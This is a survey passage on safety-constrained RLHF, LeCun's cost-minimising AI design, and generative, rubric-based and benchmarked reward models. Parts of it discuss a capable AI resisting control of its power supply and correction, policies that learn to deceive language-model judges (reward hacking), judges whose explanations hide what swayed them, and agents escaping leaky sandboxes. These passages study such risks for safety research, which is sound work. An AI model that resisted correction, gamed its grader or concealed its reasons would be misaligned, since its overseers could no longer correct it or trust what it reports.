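Later researchers have mostly kept the separate reward and cost models and focused on the limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained policy meets this limit. Developers estimate the average cost from a sample of responses, and a sample can look safe by luck. Suppose the limit is zero, and 1,000 responses have an average cost of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% upper bound on the true average is about +0.002, so a developer who wants that much confidence should reject the policy. With 4,000 responses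 and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be about −0.024 and the policy would pass. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, builds this kind of confidence requirement into training.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors. RAD addresses rare disasters by constraining the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. SafeDPO adapts DPO to the same constrained problem. The paper's own method, LARA, balances reward against cost during text generation without changing the policy's weights.

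These methods give better control over the cost model's scores, but guarantees about those scores apply to harm only if the cost model measures harm correctly. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the final Beaver reward and cost models to measure helpfulness and harm when it tests a new algorithm on a small language model. Any errors in the 2023 labels used to train those models carry over into the new results.

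### LeCun's proposal to act by minimising costs

Safe RLHF uses the cost model to train the policy, but not when the policy answers a user. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants a system to minimise costs every time it acts. He set out this design in *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2023 lecture at MIT, and later founded AMI Labs, a company that aims to build "controllable and safe" systems.

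1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. A world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, works out what would follow from a possible sequence of actions.
3. A task cost measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail costs penalise dangerous states at every step on the way.
4. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, carries out the first action or actions, and plans again.

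Engineers already control machines this way, using a method called model predictive control. A chatbot built like this would plan an abstract representation of its answer, with guardrail costs for toxicity and factual errors, and a language model would then put the plan into words. LeCun claims such a system would not need RLHF.

The costs come in two parts. The first, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage or the violation of a behavioural rule, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The second, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. LeCun has suggested guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans, along with many low-level rules. One such rule, quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, is not to swing an arm near people,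 especially while holding a kitchen knife.

Guardrails that are treated as costs need weights, just as harm does in Safe RLHF. For example, a robot carrying a knife across a kitchen might have two routes. The direct route has a task cost of 4 and a guardrail cost of 2 because it passes close to someone, and the detour has a task cost of 7 and no guardrail cost. If the guardrail has a weight of 1, the direct route's total cost is 6, so the robot takes it. The robot takes the detour only if the weight is above 1.5. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that LeCun has a module called the configurator set these weights, but that he doesn't specify the guardrail terms or how the configurator would learn to adjust the weights.

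Researchers have built systems with parts of this design. *SafeDreamer* (2023) plans with a world model, adds up the predicted cost over several steps, and balances reward against cost with a multiplier. Its cost model is learned, whereas LeCun's guardrails are supposed to be fixed.

### Safety as engineering

LeCun expects developers to make such systems safe gradually, as they do with other machines. In the 2024 version of the lecture, given at Harvard, he proposes solving alignment through trial and error and tests in sandboxes (isolated computer environments). He adds that people already design objectives for humans and for "superhuman entities" (presumably organisations such as companies) through law-making. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records his comparison with aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

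LeCun still held this view in 2026. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called recent incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes. In one of these incidents, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. If he is right, the incidents also show that the sandboxes his own method relies on can fail.

LeCun's view of language models seems to have softened. The lectures say that they "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." because if each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e=0.001$, a 1,000-token answer would be correct only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so it does not apply to a model that checks and corrects its work. Park Ji-eun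 (박지은, 2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reports that in October 2026 LeCun told an audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper standards AI is safer to develop than jets. Both statements can be true if fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rare without ruling them out. LeCun still argues in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that fine-tuning always leaves a long tail of questions it did not cover.

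### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows what to put in the hard-wired cost. The 2022 paper that introduced LeCun's design suggests terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. A capable system that minimises hunger, meaning a low battery, has a reason to stop people from controlling its power supply. Removing the three terms would not be enough, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference.

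The paper also suggests terms to make the system care about people, such as a low cost when it perceives joy in humans nearby. Byrnes tries to work out how developers would build such a term. People would rate video frames on whether the humans in them are joyful, in pain or praising the system. Developers would train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. The result would be a standard learned reward model, which Byrnes expects to fail in unfamiliar situations. It might give an excellent score to people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the machine. The critic could make similar mistakes about plans unlike any it has seen. Such errors might be rare, but a planner tends to find them because it searches for the lowest cost.

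In a comment under the post, one reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal representation instead of raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the first problem, but objected that people would struggle to label such representations, and that the representations would keep changing as the world model learned while the cost stayed fixed. Another reader suggested treating "immutable" as "changed slowly and with caution", so that developers would revise the cost between versions of the system.

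LeCun partly concedes the point in his Harvard lecture, where he lists learning cost modules among the problems still to solve. He and Byrnes then disagree about when to solve it. LeCun would refine the cost modules while building the system. Byrnes replies that the problem may take a long time to solve even with trial and error, and that developers who leave it until last could learn to build powerful systems before they know how to make them care about people.

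### What trained cost models can settle

Safe RLHF provides evidence that people can specify harm well enough to be useful without writing a formula for it. Dai and colleagues used fourteen categories of harm and many labelled examples, which were enough to make harmful answers rare on their test prompts. Their method was also the kind of trial and error that LeCun recommends, and it worked for a system whose mistakes people could read and mark.

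The method worked, but the researchers replaced the cost model in every round, after deliberately looking for prompts that the policy handled badly. The lower accuracy in later rounds suggests that a cost model frozen after the first round would have faced cases it had not been trained to judge. This supports revising the cost between versions, contrary to the 2022 paper's insistence that it must never change.

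LeCun's design also depends on a world model, and cost models can't show whether its predictions are good enough. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use such predictions to check the actions of language-model agents. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety, and the benefit varied between models and environments. The strictest use of predictions needed much more computation and could reduce the number of tasks completed. These agents don't have LeCun's architecture, so the study doesn't test his whole design, but it is a reason for caution about the part that relies on predictions.

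A low rate of harmful answers also can't settle Byrnes's main worry, because Beaver-v3 only writes one reply to one prompt. It does not search through plans, and it can't act to stop its developers from retraining it. A closer test would give a strong planner a frozen cost model in a secure sandbox and have people inspect the plans with the lowest costs. If many were harmful, that would support Byrnes. Good results would support LeCun, but only for plans that people can judge. Trial and error also requires developers to be able to notice and correct failures, and Byrnes expects a capable system with the wrong costs to resist correction.

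## Reward models that write out their reasons or follow a rubric

The reward and cost models described so far are scalar models, which return a number without an explanation. A generative reward model writes an assessment of the responses and then gives a verdict or score, which a simple program extracts from the text. Developers can train a model specially for this task or prompt an ordinary language model to do it, in which case they usually call the model a judge.

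*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says their presentation went terribly and they froze in front of everyone. Response A sympathises and lists ways to recover. Response B explains the role of the amygdala and advises more practice. A scalar model might give A 1.9 and B 0.3. A generative model might write that A acknowledges the user's feelings while B is clinical and insensitive, and conclude that A is better. The generative model can also draw on its written assessment when it produces the verdict, so it can count words or check a sum first, whereas a scalar model has to produce its score in a single pass.

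### Training on verdicts, then voting

Preference pairs can also be used to train a generative reward model, although they don't show what its written assessment should contain. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-GRM in two stages. For each prompt, the model writes a few principles for judging the responses, uses them to criticise each response, and scores each response from 1 to 10.

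1. The researchers sampled several assessments for each prompt in existing preference datasets. They discarded assessments that gave the wrong response the top score, along with prompts that the model always got right, and trained the model to imitate the rest.
2. The model wrote new assessments, and reinforcement learning gave it a reward of 1 if the preferred response got the highest score and −1 if it did not.

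Neither stage grades the reasoning. In the first stage, the researchers sometimes told the model which response was best, and the model took shortcuts in some of the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

A scalar model gives a response the same score every time, but a generative model can write a different assessment on each attempt, so developers can sample several and add up the scores. If four assessments score two responses 7–7, 8–6, 6–7 and 7–6, the first response wins by 28 to 26, even though one assessment is a tie and another favours the second response. The researchers shuffled the responses before each attempt to cancel out any preference for one position. They also trained a separate scalar model to predict which assessments had reached the right verdict, and counted only the half it rated highest.

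DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9 on a set of reward model benchmarks with one randomly sampled assessment, 71.0 with 32, and 72.8 with 32 and the filter. A single assessment scored 69.9 when the model always chose its most probable next word instead of sampling at random. Compared with that score, using 32 assessments gained only 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter.

### Rubrics

DeepSeek-GRM chooses its own criteria for each prompt. With a rubric, someone writes the criteria in advance, and the grader only has to decide whether a response meets each one. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. A cheaper model then graded each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was

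$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight.

Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The response says that ibuprofen can make the tablets less effective, and suggests either taking paracetamol instead or skipping the blood pressure tablets on days when they take ibuprofen. The rubric below is invented, but its weights are the ones Gunjal and colleagues used.

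| Criterion | Type and weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken some tablets | Essential, 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Advises the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist | Important, 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Suggests an alternative painkiller | Optional, 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Avoids telling the user to stop prescribed medicine | Pitfall, 0.9 | No | 0 |

The response earns 1.3 of 2.9 points, a reward of 0.45. If it also told the user to ask a pharmacist, the reward would rise to 0.69. A short, safe answer that met only the first and last criteria would get 0.66. The dangerous answer with the pharmacist advice would score higher than the safe one because points for completeness can make up for a serious error. The rubric also has no penalty for false statements that its criteria don't cover.

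Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating. This worked better than summing points in most of their tests, although a sum is easier to inspect. They used such ratings to train a small policy and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge had no rubric, 34.8% with human-written rubrics, and 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers. It scored 32.0% with model-written rubrics produced without reference answers, so models can apparently write the rubrics if they have a good answer to work from. However, HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it favours policies trained to satisfy them.

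Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes some that penalise invalid steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the answer alone would miss.

### Written principles and labels from a model

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. A constitution is a list of principles that applies to every prompt, whereas most rubrics apply to a single prompt. People write the principles, for example that the assistant should choose the less harmful response. A language model then reads a prompt, two responses and a principle, and picks the response that fits the principle better. Its choices form preference pairs, which are used to train a reward model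 in the usual way. In Anthropic's original version, the language model labeled responses for harm, while people still labeled them for helpfulness.

This replaces thousands of human judgements about harm with a short human-written text that outsiders can read and dispute. But the text leaves a lot open, so the labels depend on how the labelling model interprets words like "harmful". If that interpretation is wrong, the same error recurs throughout the dataset.

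### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues, at the company StepFun and Tsinghua University, studied what happens when training checks only the verdict. In their example, a model correctly prefers Response A but explains that its bulleted list makes it easier to scan. A policy trained against that model could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

The researchers compared two generative models with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, chose the preferred response in 74.1% of comparisons, and RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, did so in 74.7%. They then used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

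To find out why, they tested the reasons as well as the verdicts.

1. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote a reference explanation for each comparison. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of three human reviewers. Two other datasets had labels but no comments, so it wrote a justification for the known answer.
2. Gemini-3-Pro then read the reward model's assessment and decided whether it identified the factors that settled the choice. Vague praise, such as calling one response more detailed, did not count.
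3. The researchers calculated a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons were right.

RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, so its fidelity score was only $0.747\times0.410\approx30.6\%$.

R-Align introduces a training method of the same name that gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and a checking model approves the reasons. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did the checking because Gemini-3-Pro would have cost too much to run throughout training. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, in percent.

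| Reward model | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |

Training on verdicts alone made the verdicts slightly better and the reasons worse. R-Align improved both.

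R-Align also produced better policies. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9 on eight tests before reinforcement learning, 59.4 after training with the verdict-only model, and 61.7 after training with the R-Align model. The gains over the verdict-only model were largest on three tests of general conversation. Language models grade those tests and may share preferences with the models that wrote and checked the reasons. A smaller R-Align model with 8 billion parameters also raised the policy's average, but reduced its score on an instruction-following test from 32.0 to 26.9.

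Lai and colleagues then asked which measure of a reward model best predicts how good the trained policy will be. On HelpSteer3, the policy's average score had a correlation of r = 0.366 with label accuracy and r = 0.947 with the fidelity score. The contrast was similar on the other two datasets.

These correlations rest on about seven reward models, whose label accuracy varied only between 73% and 76%. Much of the difference between the two correlations comes from one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published scores are about 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. The study is therefore good evidence that checking reasons can catch a bad reward model that label accuracy misses, but much weaker evidence that label accuracy is generally a poor guide.

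In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, found the same problem by comparing models' reasons with people's. They split HelpSteer3 raters' comments into separate points, then asked 19 models for their five main reasons for each verdict. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points. When the researchers trained a model on verdicts alone, the share it recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the model for human-like reasons as well as for its verdicts raised the share of human points it recovered to 37%.

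*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that correct verdicts with flawed critiques are common in pairwise comparisons but very rare in mathematics. A guess between two responses is right half the time, whereas bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer to a maths problem because there are many possible answers.

In Lai and colleagues' test, Gemini-3-Pro gave wrong reasons for only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, which seems to conflict with the 40% ceiling that Wang and colleagues found. But Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the explanations its reasons were compared with, and it made the comparison itself. The test is also easier because it requires only the deciding factors, not every point that people raised.

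### What people still have to supply

Generative reward models and rubrics reduce the number of ratings people must give, but training still needs human labels to establish which verdicts are correct. Wang and colleagues argue that training also needs human reasons, because reasons written by language models leave out most of what people noticed. Collecting human reasons need not add much work when raters already explain their choices, as HelpSteer3's raters did.

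People are also needed to check the graders. Lai and colleagues had people repeat Gemini-3-Pro's checks on 53 assessments, and their decisions closely matched the model's, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.90. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three strongest judges agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Someone still has to choose the principles and the weights. In the ibuprofen example, making the pitfall outweigh all the other criteria together would be a decision about values, however accurate the grader is.

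### Accuracy and price

Written reasoning usually improves accuracy when the base model and the data are the same. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples to judge pairs of responses with or without reasoning first. It averaged 84.2 on three benchmarks with reasoning and 77.6 without, though the reasoning mode had also received extra training. A scalar model built on the same base, from the Skywork series by Liu and colleagues, reached 83.2 after training on tens of millions of curated pairs. Reasoning can apparently make up for a shortage of data, but scalar models with enough good data do almost as well.

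Generative models do not always outperform scalar ones. The DeepSeek team trained a scalar model on the same base model and compatible data. It predicted people's votes better than DeepSeek-GRM (68.3% against 64.7%) and was better at recognising correct answers (66.7% against 59.8%), but it did worse on two broader benchmarks. *Think Twice* (2025) found that generative models did not consistently beat scalar ones, and that small reasoning models could do worse than weak scalar ones.

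Writing out reasons takes considerably more computation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites one comparison in which generative models took about five times as long per 1,000 samples, and another in which they wrote about 900 tokens per judgement while the simpler model produced one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) trained judges to imitate a larger model's scores. Agreement with that model, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 79.9 for a judge that wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average, 86.0 for one that wrote 200, and 89.3 for one that wrote 982. During policy training, the judge needed as many graphics processors as the policy did.

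Developers can therefore save money by using reasoning only for hard cases. Wu and colleagues' model reasons only when its immediate verdict is uncertain, which cut the number of tokens by 22.5% without reducing accuracy. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two designs differently, with a scalar model that takes generated reasoning as input. This model matched or beat much larger models of both kinds on two benchmarks, but the reasoning still has to be generated.

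### Openness to manipulation

GLM-5's developers reported that generative reward models are harder for a policy to exploit than scalar ones, and the experiments at Meta and Yale partly support this. Those experiments used a larger model as the standard for quality. Policies trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning soon began to score worse with the larger model, even though some of those judges agreed with it almost as well as the reasoning judges did. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving by the same measure, but largely because they learned to write text that deceives language-model judges, including the larger model. The apparent resistance to exploitation therefore came partly from a weakness that the reasoning judges and the larger model shared.

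Rubrics can fail because the grader makes mistakes or because the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues measured grader mistakes by comparing several graders with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common choice, wrongly marked criteria as met in 10.3% of medical judgements and 19.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 5% of judgements in both fields. A typical mistake was to accept a response that did only one of two things a criterion required.

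A better grader can't correct an incomplete rubric. After a policy was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. The researchers note that they haven't shown that this imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, and all the judges were language models, but the result is what one would expect from the ibuprofen rubric.

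### Whether written reasons can be audited

Readable reasons should make a reward model easier to audit. If the written reason for preferring a response to an upset user is its bullet points, a developer can see the mistake, which a score of 1.9 would not reveal. But reading the reasons is enough to audit the model only if those reasons produced the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to pairs of answers to test whether a model's explanations reveal what influenced its choices. In one experiment, they labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the same answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, yet its explanations never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations for factual questions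 but only 5% for creative writing, although the labels shifted its choices by about 30 points in both.

The study used only 100 pairs per condition and models that are now old. The judges also gave a brief reason after the verdict, so a model that reasons at length before deciding might do better. Still, reasoning first doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from the reasons. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for matching human reasons, it began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

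Reading a model's stated reasons can therefore expose bad ones, but it can't show that a verdict with good reasons is sound. Changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict changes is a more direct test, and it works just as well on scalar models.

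## Testing a reward model against held-out judgements

The standard test works for both scalar and generative reward models. Developers set some preference pairs aside before training, then measure the model's pairwise accuracy, which is the share of those pairs where it picks the same response as the rater. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

### The ceiling on accuracy

A reward model can't score perfectly against individual raters' judgements, because raters disagree with each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each contractor would side with the majority about 84% of the time. A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would then also score about 84% against single labels, and none could do better, because a reward model can't predict which rater will depart from the majority.

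The figure of 84% holds only if all pairs are equally hard. If everyone agreed on 46% of the pairs and opinion split evenly on the rest, two raters would still agree 73% of the time, since $0.46+0.54\times0.5=0.73$, but the best possible score would also be 73%. Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between these two values. The InstructGPT reward model predicted its own raters' choices 72.4% of the time, so it may have been at its limit or as much as 11 points below it.

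Developers can narrow this range by collecting several labels on some of the test pairs. More labels per pair also raise the ceiling. If all pairs are equally hard and the majority of three raters decides each answer, a perfect predictor scores about 93%.

Accuracy counts a narrow miss and a large error equally, although they can affect a policy differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training, and some of them help. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the reasons behind a verdict, which mattered in the R-Align experiments, or how widely the scores vary, which affects how well a policy learns.

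Accuracy alone does not show whether a reward model is less confident when it is wrong. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that draws many possible scores for each response instead of one. The model was right on 80.8% of one set of helpfulness comparisons. When it skipped the 30% of pairs where it was least certain which response was better, it was right on 88.1% of the rest. A developer could have people judge the skipped pairs.

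### The main public tests

Researchers can't use held-out labels from one developer's raters to compare different developers' reward models, so they have built shared tests. Most of these tests avoid disagreement among raters by using pairs in which one response has a definite fault.

The Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench*, the first widely used test of reward models, in March 2024. Its comparisons cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the rejected responses have a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Three of the five best models at launch were chat models trained with DPO, tested through their implicit rewards. NVIDIA's best HelpSteer2-Preference model later scored 94.1% on it, which left little room to tell good models apart.

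RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts to separate style from substance. Its right and wrong answers differ by a small error, and each comes in plainer and more elaborate versions. In the easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 of 88.9% on the easy comparisons, 71.9% on the normal ones and 42.1% on the hard ones. Its average was 67.6%, but on the hard comparisons it did worse than guessing because it usually preferred the more elaborate wrong answer. A model a third of its size, trained on the same data, scored 42.4% on the hard comparisons, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated pairs reached 86.5%.

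*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users, who chose between responses from 20 language models. Nobody checked whether the users were right. The other part has 2,555 prompts from five public tests with checkable answers, and 32 responses to each prompt from a single model. These responses resemble one another, as they do during training. Their errors are ones the model really makes, whereas other tests often create wrong answers by altering a good one or telling a model to make a mistake.

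With 32 responses, researchers can also measure how best-of-N selection changes as N grows. On a programming test, many reward models began to pick worse answers as N increased, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

The most accurate system that Frick and colleagues tested, a group of language-model judges, matched about 69% of the users' votes. The best model from Liu and colleagues later matched 77.3%. Each pair has only one vote, so the data can't show how much higher a reward model could score.

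Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original and less open to contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from previously unreleased real conversations. For most prompts, the reward model must rate one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Small weaknesses lower the score more in this format. A model that rates the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time would put it first only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

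The table lists the six domains and the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the published results.

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers established the right answer | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed on which responses were accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
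| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a check by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics applied by GPT-4o, then a check by hand | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Written by the researchers with help from AI models | 81.2 |

The Ties questions have several right answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good, and a reward model that strongly prefers one of them would train a policy to give the same answer every time. To do well, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right answers. Scores of 2.0 for red, 1.8 for green and 0.5 for grey would pass.

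The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. A developer whose users rarely set exact constraints or ask questions with many short answers should weight the domains differently.

| Test | Size | What decides the right answer | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Usually a known fault in the other response | 50% |
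| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | A small error, with style varied separately | 50% |
| PPE, votes | 16,038 pairs | One user's choice | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | An answer key or a program | 50% on pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | Programs, language models and manual checks | 25% |

Only the votes in PPE record what ordinary users preferred. The other tests mainly measure whether a reward model detects errors that most people would want to avoid. This is useful, but a model that does it well can still be poor at judging tone, tact or taste.

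### Who leads, and on which test

In Malik and colleagues' published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads RewardBench 2 with 84.1, ahead of a model nine times its size with 82.1. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 85.0 for a different kind of system, in which a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, follows a written procedure for judging responses and decides which rubrics, checklists and programs to consult for each one. The same language model scored 81.1 with an ordinary judging prompt. Because some domains have few prompts, sampling alone makes each overall score uncertain by about a point, so Skill-RM and the Skywork model are effectively tied.

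The tie doesn't hold on other tests. In IF-RewardBench, reward models rank responses by how well they follow instructions, including instructions given over several turns. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The Skywork model scored 0.133, while Skill-RM, using a procedure written for this kind of task, scored 0.524. Yet the Skywork model had the best instruction-following score among the leading models in Malik and colleagues' results.

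Results that Wang and colleagues compiled in September 2026 show how much the order can change from one test to another.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE, votes | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 64.2 | 72.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 52.3 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 64.9 | 67.7 | 73.1 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | 62.8 | 67.1 |

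QRM-Gemma-2-27B ties with NVIDIA's Nemotron model on RewardBench 2 but predicts users' votes only slightly better than chance. Starling-RM-34B, which ranked first when RewardBench launched, scores 31 points lower than QRM on RewardBench 2 but 10 points higher on predicting users' votes.

Malik and colleagues found much closer agreement between tests. Across 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with scores on the other tests at 0.89 to 0.97. But the researchers had trained all 17 models themselves, from a few base models and datasets, and had chosen them to cover a wide range of quality. Among reward models from other developers, scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated less closely. The researchers suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

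*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test for legal work, lists other specialised tests for images, answers based on retrieved documents, and agents, and concludes that results depend heavily on the task. Wang, Huo and colleagues, in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested six dimensions of preference separately and found that reward models struggle to capture several at once. High general scores don't guarantee less social bias, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). They also don't guarantee a good grasp of individual tastes, on which no model in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) scored above 76%.

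### Whether high scores lead to better policies

Developers test reward models against held-out judgements to avoid the cost of training a policy against every candidate. This saves money only if the test scores predict how good the resulting policies would be.

Scores on held-out judgements mostly predict how well reward models perform in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had one policy write 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests, which covered mathematics, code, factual questions and chat. For each of 113 reward models, they calculated the policy's results using only the responses that the reward model scored highest. These results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. The benchmark's factuality domain was the best single predictor, and its mathematics domain predicted results in both mathematics and coding. The 113 models varied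 widely in quality, so the correlation is stronger evidence that RewardBench 2 can separate good models from bad ones than that it can choose between two near the top.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. In Malik and colleagues' 17 PPO runs with Tulu 3 8B as the policy, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, about as good as one trained with DPO. A score below that range was a rough sign that the policy would turn out poorly, but the highest-scoring reward models, above the range, often failed to improve the policy at all.

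The failures had two sources, and the more damaging was a difference in base model between the reward model and the policy. The reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct barely helped Tulu 3 8B, even though the two share a pretrained network and differ only in later training. Results also fell sharply when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts, for example when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's data and the policy on Tulu's prompts. The effect of the base model persisted under a weaker KL penalty, and RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench were no better at predicting the outcome.

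The researchers reported the best version of the policy from each run, so the results would not show whether a policy later got worse with more training. Decent reward models may therefore differ more than the experiment suggests, especially in how long a developer can safely train against them.

Frick and colleagues had earlier tested nine reward models by asking people to judge policies trained with them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the responses, and the researchers paired its highest-scoring response with a lower-ranked one to make training data for DPO. They put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena, along with three models that had not had this training, and collected 12,190 votes in six days. The original Llama model had a rating of 1178 and the best trained policy 1216, which means users would prefer the trained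 one about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement.

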